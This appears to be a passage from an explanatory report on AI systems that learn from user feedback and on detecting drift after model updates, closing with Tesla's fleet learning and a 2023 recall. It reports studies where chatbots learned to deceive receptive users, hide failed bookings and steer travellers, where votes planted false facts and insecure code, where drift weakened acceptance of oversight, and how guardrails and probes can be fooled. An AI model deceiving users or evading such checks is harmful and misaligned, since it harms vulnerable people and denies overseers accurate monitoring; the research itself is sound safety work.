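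The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to mislead people who liked red. In another, nothing distinguished the users at first, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with receptive users and 20% of those with the others. A manufacturer therefore could not prevent this targeting by deleting words like "gullible" from the notes.

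### Safety tests and filters

The standard safety tests that Williams and colleagues used, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, barely detected the change. Even the chatbots trained only with receptive users often scored about the same as before training, and the chatbot trained with 2% receptive users scored the same as the original. The tests include quiz questions and requests for opinions on poems, but no users who resemble that 2%.

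The team also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, and in some runs these made up three-quarters of it. This did little to change how the therapy chatbot treated receptive users, but it improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Filtering the feedback worked better, though not reliably. Before each round of training, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, checked for harmful conversations so that the chatbot would not learn from them as successes. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, and none was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

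In the booking setting, the filter could see the tool's errors, and its instructions stated that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A traveller will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never suspect that the chatbot had a reason for discouraging the trip.

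An AI judge that read the chatbots' conversations recognised the overt harm but often missed this subtler steering. Only the developer can run such a check, because it requires conversations like those used in training. OpenAI later began testing new models on recent real conversations, which is a partial version of this check.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues designed their experiment so that some users would reward harmful behaviour. It shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users, if they exist and it can recognise them. The experiment does not estimate how many such users there are.

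The simulation also made the harmful behaviour easier to learn. Real users rate few answers, and their ratings are inconsistent. In the simulation, every conversation received a score, and only those with the most extreme scores were used for training. The booking tool failed every time. Approval was the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with several other signals. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it happens. A trial with real users would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. However, the simulation may understate the danger, since real people have weaknesses that the prompts did not include.

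Training on real user ratings has produced similar but milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from users. Messages that had earned them often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this reward, and to 2.8% with a high weight. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. This behavior wasn't dangerous, and adjusting the weight limited it.

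*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in a live product, identifies several reasons why ratings mislead. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. (Composer's reward instead taught it to ask too many questions.) Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the ratings favoured flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct reward and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

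These results show that real ratings contain flaws a model can exploit, but not that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people.

### Planting facts and insecure code with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues examined what a malicious user could do with only prompts and votes, whereas the simulated users in the previous experiments were not trying to corrupt the chatbot. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) were malicious.

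The first experiment measured an upper limit by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, so the attacker could write both the question and the false answer. The trained model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. No customer has this access, so these figures measure how much false information a model can learn through this training method.

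An ordinary user chooses what to ask and how to vote, but the model writes the answer. An attacker therefore has to write prompts that sometimes produce the unwanted answer, and vote for it when it appears. With the same 10% share of malicious data, the results were much less uniform.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that does not exist | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Little effect |
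| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Little effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so a model that guessed would pick the planted one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the attack had stopped the model from reliably choosing the correct answer but had not yet taught it the false one. In open answers, which are closer to normal use, the false facts hardly appeared. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, only 16% of open answers contained the planted material.

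The insecure code is more worrying because it did appear in open answers. The model wrote programs that did not check that they had reached the genuine website, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Such a program works, so a customer might well keep it, as with the search box in the Composer example. The attack probably succeeded here because the model could already write this code, and the votes only had to make it do so more often. To plant a false fact, the votes had to overcome what the model had learned from a vast amount of text.

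The number of malicious votes may matter more than their share. No single user could supply 10% of the ratings of a popular chatbot, but one person could cast a hundred votes in an afternoon. In the false-news test, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a success rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and do little to cancel them.

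It is unclear whether the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. ChatGPT has far more users than this experiment had examples, and a company can discard odd requests or limit how many votes it counts from one account. The attack was also much weaker under a second training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The planted claim then appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The researchers call these effects comparable to the first set, which overstates them.

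Theoretical results are also inconclusive. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds data may need a large amount of it, but also cites a more efficient attack that reverses a small number of carefully chosen ratings. The paper proposes a defence and notes that little work has addressed how to protect training on stored ratings from deliberate attacks.

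### Learning from the user's next message

Users who are unhappy with a response often explain why in their next message, which gives more information than a thumbs-down. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train models on these messages without ratings.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method shows the model the original question again, this time together with the complaint, and measures how likely the model now finds each word of its first answer. Each word gets a score:

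score = log(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of a superfluous word drops from 0.6 to 0.06, its score is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the user had instead changed the subject, the probabilities would barely have moved and the scores would have stayed close to zero. In the examples the researchers examined, irrelevant messages had almost no effect.

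Researchers trained several models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models, taken from a collection selected for users' replies that contained some feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five main tests. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on hard maths and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved a lot in general chat but got slightly worse at the hard questions.

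The team then repeated the training of Qwen3-8B with 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. The model still improved slightly at general chat and following instructions, but its score on the hard questions fell to 13.4. So the method can work with a lot of irrelevant material, although selecting the conversations helps.

This is a narrower kind of robustness than safety requires. The five tests covered chat, instructions, hard questions, creative writing and knowledge. None measured whether the model still refused harmful requests or how it treated vulnerable people. The method could also plausibly teach sycophancy. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to give in, the method will train it to give the false answer from the start.

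Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish benign signals from hostile ones. The method also works quickly. In a separate trial with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference reversed, the model soon adapted to the new one. A user who wants fewer refusals might be able to change the model as quickly as one who wants shorter answers.

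### A small model that learned overnight

The training on real conversations used a fixed set of old logs, so mistakes could not build up from one version to the next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when mistakes can build up, using 127 runs of small Qwen models. Most runs lasted two weeks, and some lasted up to a year. In most runs, the model shopped for a simulated user in a simulated online store during the day, then trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed only a small set of added weights and left the original weights fixed.

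The choice of judge largely determined how well the model did. Without any learning, the model scored about 14 out of 100 on shopping tasks it had never practised. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 63 by day 14, and a year-long run ended at 61. Models that judged their own work improved quickly during the first week, then declined to an average of 27 by day 14. In another set of runs, the model judged itself but could also read the user's comments. Its average score peaked at 52 and had fallen to 5 after a year.

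Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model to judge the users' reactions. Some users whose purchase had failed thanked the assistant for trying and left, and an early version of the judging model counted their thanks as praise. Three of the five models trained with that version learned from such thanks on the first night, and their scores dropped to between 0 and 3.

A later version of the judge first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. On the same set of recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong. Clear approval was rare, so these models had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models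 whose judge knew the outcome. The experiment does not establish whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users don't know what happened. In a second simulation, the model handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and customers could not see the company's database. They sincerely thanked the model for tasks it had failed to complete, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the rate still fell, to 13%. In that case, most of the conversations the model learned from concerned airline tasks, and it got worse at other work.

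Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models that learned from a higher share of failures tended to have lower final scores. The correlation was strong (−0.81) but partly circular, because a model that has stopped working produces only failures to learn from. The first night provides better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 models whose runs used a separate judge of reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less.

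The experiment has other limits. The shopping model learned little except to complete a purchase, and a collapse meant that it had stopped buying. The models whose judge had access to the outcome also trained slightly differently, because they never retried a failed attempt. Kongsilp designed the shop's users, then built the better judge after seeing how those users had misled the earlier one.

### A fixed safety filter with a memory of errors

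*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from users without changing its model's weights. A guardrail is a safety filter that allows or refuses what an AI agent is about to do. When users report wrong decisions, another model turns the reports into short written rules, for example that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. The guardrail reads any relevant rules before it decides a new case. Where similar cases require opposite decisions, LiSA adds narrower rules. If no rule applies, the guardrail decides as it would have at release.

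The researchers tested LiSA on questions about privacy and harmful requests over five to ten simulated days. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses dangers or refuses needlessly. The fixed guardrail alone scored 0.818. LiSA scored 0.962 when the error reports were correct and 0.917 when 20% of them had the wrong verdict.

Much of this resistance to errors comes from a threshold for the broader rules. LiSA counts the reports for and against a rule and calculates a cautious estimate of its reliability, which the true value should exceed with 95% probability. If s reports support the rule and none contradict it, the estimate is

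0.05^(1/(s + 1))

The guardrail ignores the rule until its value reaches a threshold of 0.55. One supporting report gives a value of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so the rule needs five reports, or more if there are contradictions. Without this threshold, the score with 20% wrong verdicts fell to 0.854.

The error test is easier than it sounds, however. The simulated users reported only decisions that the guardrail had got wrong. With two possible verdicts, an incorrect report could only confirm the guardrail's mistake. A user who wants to weaken the guardrail would complain about correct refusals, but no simulated user did. The errors were also random, whereas an attacker would send consistent reports, and five of those might be enough to pass the threshold. Every report from that day with the same verdict counts in favour of a new rule, whatever the report was about, and the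 narrower rules do not have to pass a threshold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be wrong in systematic ways that their simulation does not capture.

Staff can easily delete the rules, like other written notes, and emptying the memory restores the guardrail they tested before release. They still have to test the rules, because notes can make a system with fixed weights less safe, as they did with the coding agent that wrote down its bug-fixing strategies.

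### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what users supplied, how often the system learned and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What users supplied | How often it learned | What changed | What the researchers mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, booking, advice and politics | Simulated ratings | Repeatedly, until approval levelled off | Weights | Harmful behaviour |
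| Planted facts and code | Votes, some malicious | From one set of data | Weights | Planted content in answers |
| The user's next message | Real messages | From one set of logs in the main test | Weights | General ability |
| Overnight learning | Simulated reactions | Nightly, for up to a year | Weights | Completed tasks |
| Safety filter | Simulated error reports | Daily, for 5 to 10 days | Written rules | Correct decisions |

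Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that training on messages improved general ability, but they didn't look for harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues found such harm in chatbots that looked normal on standard tests. Both findings could be true of the same model. Researchers could test this by including a few users who reward harm when they train a model on messages, then checking how the model treats those users.

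The content of the feedback probably matters too. Ratings reward whatever pleased the user, including lies. An error report in LiSA gives the decision the system should have made, so the system gains nothing by flattering the user. A follow-up message falls between the two, because it may contain a useful correction or a mistaken complaint.

Repeated training makes bad feedback more dangerous. In the therapy and shopping experiments, each version learned from reactions to the previous one, which created a feedback loop. The main test of learning from messages had no such loop. Its conversations came from other models, and the researchers did not release the new version to users and train it again.

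Planting insecure code took only one set of data, so repetition cannot explain why it worked. It worked because the attacker was consistent. Correct feedback tends to outnumber random mistakes on a subject, but an attacker can pick a subject that few other people rate. A hundred false votes about one obscure company may be a tiny share of all votes but most of the votes about that company.

Kongsilp recommends training on a user's feedback only when the user can check the result. This would have excluded users' praise for bookings that had failed without their knowing. The mushroom app could still learn from users that a photograph was blurred, but not that a mushroom is safe to eat.

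## Tests for whether a released model has changed

The researchers in these experiments knew that their models had changed because they had trained them. People who use a commercial model often have to work out from its answers whether it has changed. This is difficult because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The same model may answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between two answers is weak evidence that anyone has altered it. The manufacturer knows when it releases a new version, but it also has to separate real changes in behaviour from chance.

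### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the study seemed to confirm it.

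The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had confused changed behaviour with lost ability. The June model's score collapsed because it put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered. When Chen and colleagues later removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March, so the model had become better at programming. The formatting change still mattered to customers whose software ran the model's output directly.

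The criticism of the prime-number test is weaker. The study at first used only primes. In the essay's test of 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The essay's composites had no factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in a random sample are even, and the March model could recognise even numbers as composite.

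The study also found that GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey between March and June. Chance explains only a small part of this change, because two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version to 7.0%.

### Counting changed outcomes

A company can make a similar comparison each time it updates a system. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for this, as part of a framework for weighing what an AI system delivers against its costs and risks. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The behavioural drift between two versions is

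D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

or the share of requests on which the outcome type differs. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and its formula makes no allowance for chance. The example below uses invented numbers to add one.

Suppose a company sends the same 1,000 requests to the old and new versions of its chatbot.

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 860 | 40 |
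| Old version refuses | 40 | 60 |

Each version answers 900 requests and refuses 100, so the refusal rate is unchanged. But the outcome differs on 80 requests, so D is 8%. The 40 newly answered requests might include one for help with a weapon, and the 40 newly refused ones might include a patient's question about a safe dose.

The company then runs each version a second time. Two runs of the old version disagree on 20 requests, and two runs of the new version disagree on 40, an average of 30. Subtracting this average from the 80 requests on which the old and new versions disagreed leaves 50, or 5%. Chance would typically move that result by nine or ten requests, so the company can be confident that something has changed. It needs repeat runs of both versions because the new one may be less consistent, as GPT-3.5 was in June.

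The subtraction has an exact meaning. If the old version refuses a request with probability p and the new one with probability q, then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The terms before the bracket give the chance that the two versions disagree. The bracket gives the average chance that two runs of the same version disagree. A request that the old version always answered and the new one always refuses adds 1 to the total. A request whose chance of refusal rises from 10% to 40% adds only 0.09. The company should therefore treat 50 as the minimum number of requests affected. To identify them, it can run the 80 requests several more times on each version.

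Opposite changes also partly cancelled out in the ChatGPT study. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by about 4 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If no answer changed from wrong to wrong, about 8% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

A high D can come from an improvement, since an update may refuse requests that the old version should have refused. D also ignores what an answer contains, so a low value is not reassuring. If the mushroom app called a death cap poisonous in March and edible in April, D would be zero because the app answered both times. D would also have been zero for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update on the question about the cereal café. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring the answers for correctness.

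### A test with a known margin of error

Scoring the content of answers adds another source of error, because the scorer can be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) shows how to measure these errors. The method resembles checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which tested whether a model declines resources or access that its task does not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each question came in six wordings. The tests also included 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate AI model labelled each answer as aligned or not. The two models tested were Qwen3.5-9B,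 which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot.

To measure the noise, Kaplan asked 40 combinations of model, training and settings every question twice, so any difference between the two runs had to be due to chance. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but rises and falls mostly cancelled out, leaving an average change of 0.6 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models, since the labelling model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same answers again. Asking more questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better labelling model.

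Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on sets of 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers in each set ranged from none to all. Because any fine-tuning can change behaviour, Kaplan mainly compared the results with those of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Kaplan had not planned this before-and-after comparison, but it is another case of harmless training data weakening a model's safety.

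The test detected the deliberate damage. With reasoning on, Qwen gave aligned answers about self-interest 96.6% of the time after training on correct advice and 84.5% after training on harmful advice.

The smallest drift that the test can reliably detect is

2.8 × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. The test would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. The table gives examples in percentage points.

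| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because it nearly always gives the aligned answer and so its answers vary little. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point drift in Llama's self-interest would take about 140 questions (30 × (10.8 ÷ 5)²), and a company that retrains as often as Cursor would have to run them for every release. The test of harmful requests is the least precise, and a 10-point fall in refusals could easily go unnoticed.

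### Drift that a test can hide

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary test of seven traits. In that test, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. If all seven traits counted equally, these two changes alone would have lowered the overall score by nearly 5 points, so the other five traits must have improved by about 3 points each on average, possibly by chance, and hidden part of the damage.

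When testing many traits separately, one may look bad by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two traits before the main experiments. The estimated fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12 but was still clearly real.

Much larger changes appeared when the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen answered without reasoning. The next table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers about self-interest fell with and without reasoning.

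| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on could have correctly ruled out a drift of more than 3 points in either direction for that setting, but the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. In another experiment, even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the drift at 75%.

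The study tested two small models that the researcher had damaged on purpose. It did not test a commercial provider's updates or a model that deliberately hides its drift. AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, so a model could pass even if it behaves well only on questions that look like a test. A fixed set of questions also cannot detect changes in the world around a frozen model, such as a change in a hospital's patients.

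### Safety filters on an updated model

An update can also break a safety filter that the company did not change. Some filters are small classifiers that use the internal numbers a model produces as it processes text. They need less computing power than a second language model, but they depend on those numbers keeping the same meaning. If the company updates the model but not the filter, the filter receives numbers unlike those it was trained on.

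Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They trained a simple classifier on 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, using the internal numbers that small Qwen models produced for each comment. They then kept the classifier fixed and shifted the numbers for the test comments. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

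The classifier's AUC began at 85–90% and changed little for shifts below 0.01, on a scale where the vector representing each comment has length 1. At a shift of 0.028, AUC was 49.75%, about what guessing would give. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. A company that monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

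The study describes a shift of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, which would make almost any update look dangerous. That figure fits only one of its three kinds of shift, in which every comment's numbers move by 0.02 in the same direction. The random shift adds noise of about 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, giving a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and a turn of roughly 31 degrees. The reported collapse under the one-directional shift is also puzzling, because such a shift should raise or lower nearly all scores together and barely change their order. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may work differently and list the size of real shifts as unknown.

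In experiments, real changes to models did less damage to this ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained filters on two open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the filters. Storing the weights less precisely to save money did almost no harm. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 5 points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and 13.75% of the filters had an AUC below 70%, which Duan counts as unusable. Filters for personal data degraded most and filters for refusals least. In a sample of cases, retraining the filter recovered nearly all of the typical loss, so the updated models still contained the information the filters use.

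A filter can fail even if its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested filters on public model releases and post-training steps. They set each filter to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model beneath it. AUC never moved by more than 0.58 points in the 18 main comparisons, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In another case, replacing version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2 reduced the share of harmful prompts the filter caught from 73.8% to 36.5%.

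This happens because an update can move all the scores up or down together. Their order stays the same, but the cut-off above which the filter flags a prompt is now in the wrong place. To correct it, the company runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moves the cut-off to the score that 1% of them exceed. Shire and Kim found that this restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase, without anyone having to label new examples.

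### What outsiders and manufacturers can see

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model, but they can query it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that costs about 14 cents a year per service. Every hour, it sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. The probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the check looks for a shift that is large compared with the usual variation. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes.

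They could not tell whether a provider had altered the model or only the software and machines that run it. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities that the check needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, because a tiny change in the weights can then make one of them more likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried this on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

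Such checks can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. To find that out, outsiders have to compare its behaviour before and after the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. The results differed between the chat app and the developer interface, and between dates for nominally the same model. According to Kaplan, the audit tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

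The manufacturer can find out much more, if it keeps the right records.

| Task | Outsider who can query the model | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a change | Send the same prompts regularly | Log each change to weights, instructions, filters and servers |
| Finding the cause | Rarely possible without the company's help | Restore one part at a time and compare |
| Running the old version again | Only while the company offers it | Possible if it kept the checkpoint and the code around it |
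| Measuring the effect on users | Prepared questions and conversations | Also real refusals, complaints, retries and cases passed to staff |
| Looking inside the model | Impossible if the weights are secret | Compare internal numbers before and after |

Internal measurements can reveal drift that a model's reasoning keeps out of its answers. In the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the version trained only on harmful advice. But training on correct advice also moved this measure, without making the model's answers about self-interest worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. The manufacturer would therefore need a comparison model with harmless training to interpret the measurement.

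Manufacturers can also overlook changes in their own products. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic took weeks to detect them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A log of changes to the weights would not have revealed these faults, because they were in the systems that ran the model. The 14-cent check also covers those systems, and its developers suggest that providers run it on their own services.

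## Cars and maps that learn from drivers

Someone has to judge a chatbot's answers to find out whether it has become worse, but driving often produces a clear result. If a car passes under a bridge at full speed, for example, the bridge was not in its way. In September 2016 Tesla announced that it would collect such results from its customers' cars and use them to decide where to limit automatic braking, a method it called fleet learning.

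### Teaching cars where not to brake

Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes the difficulty of making a car brake on radar alone. Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had relied mainly on a camera, supported by radar. Tesla wanted radar to be able to trigger braking by itself because it works through fog, rain and snow. But metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a soda can with its hollow end towards the car can register as a large obstacle. Overhead signs and bridges are even harder to handle. If a sign stands on a rise, or the road dips under a bridge, the object seems to be straight ahead. Navigation data and GPS height readings are not accurate enough to show that the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake.

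Tesla planned to introduce braking based on radar alone in stages. At first, the cars would take no action on stationary objects such as signs and bridges. Each car would record the objects' positions, compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of harmless objects and their locations. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would begin to brake gently. The braking force would increase as the system's confidence level rose, reaching full strength when it was about 99.99% certain of a collision.

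As an invented example, suppose 100,000 cars each pass 50 signs and bridges a day, and the radar mistakes one in 10,000 of these for an obstacle in the road. The cars would then make 500 needless emergency stops a day, each of which endangers whoever is driving behind. The same bridge will fool one car after another, so a list of known bridges could prevent most of these stops.

The plan also included a kind of pre-release test, because Tesla would test the cars' judgement on real roads before it affected anyone. The data would be hard to fake, since someone who wanted to plant a false entry in Tesla's list would have had to drive several Teslas past the spot. By comparison, 4chan's users took five minutes to share a trick that made Tay repeat anything. Careless users would also be less of a problem than in a mushroom app, where someone can tap "confirm" without looking, because a driver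 can't pass through a real obstacle such as a concrete wall.

### What a safe pass proves

If an object blocked the lane, drivers would brake or swerve. When a few drivers pass without doing either, that is good evidence that the object wasn't blocking the lane that day, but much weaker evidence about dangers that come and go.

Suppose a broken-down truck stands under a particular sign 1% of the time. The chance that five passing cars all miss it is

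0.99^5 ≈ 95%

It would take 299 passes to have a 95% chance of meeting the truck even once. Tesla said "several".

Listing a sign does no harm if the system can separate the sign's echo from that of a truck beneath it. But Tesla's original problem was that the car could not tell whether a metal object ahead was above the road or on it, and a truck under a listed sign poses the same problem. Tesla did not explain how it would deal with this. The camera, which worked separately, might see the truck, and so might the driver.

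The road can also change permanently. Roadworks might shift the lanes so that the post of a listed sign now stands where cars used to drive. All the earlier passes were safe, but they describe a road that no longer exists, so no amount of old data protects against this drift, which comes from a change in the world. New data would reveal the change, because drivers would brake or steer away at that spot, but it would arrive too late to protect the first car.

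Tesla described how an object gets on to the list but not how it comes off. A cautious designer might let every entry expire unless cars newly passing the object renewed it, and suspend an entry as soon as one driver braked hard nearby. I think it is reasonable to require much more evidence to add an entry than to remove one, because a wrong addition can switch off braking that somebody needs, while a wrong removal brings back a false alarm, which is also dangerous but usually less so.

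### What Tesla's cars learn today

Even in 2016, the individual car did not learn much. It collected observations, and Tesla stored what it learned from them in a database. Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reproduces release notes that mention another use of such data, a feature that adjusted speed in bends using road curvature measured by the fleet. A list of places has the same advantages as other written notes, so Tesla could delete one bridge from it without retraining a model.

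Teslarati reports that Tesla later stopped using radar in cars in the test programme for Full Self-Driving, its more ambitious driver-assistance software, and relied on cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. Drivers who joined the programme automatically agreed to send Tesla usage data, images and video linked to their car.

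Tesla uses material like this to retrain its driving models centrally. It sends the result to cars as a numbered software version, and each car runs a frozen model. No public evidence shows that a Tesla retrains its driving model on its owner's trips. Tesla's recall filings identify the faulty and repaired software by version, which would make little sense if each car's model had changed separately. A car could still store facts about places without changing its model, and Tesla publishes too little to rule this out.

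A centrally trained model can recognise an overhead sign that no Tesla has passed before, because it has learned what such signs look like in general. Tesla can also test the whole model before anyone drives with it. But if the model is wrong about one kind of bridge, it is wrong about every bridge of that kind at once, and staff can't correct the error by deleting an entry. They have to produce a new version and install it in the cars.

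### The recall of two million Teslas

Carmakers fix software with over-the-air updates, which the car downloads. In the United States, an update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall. A large test of how well these updates work began on 12 December 2023, when Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The software had not learned the defect, but the case matters for learning systems because their manufacturers rely on the same kind of update to fix them.

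The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Autosteer's warnings and checks may not have been enough to stop drivers from misusing it.

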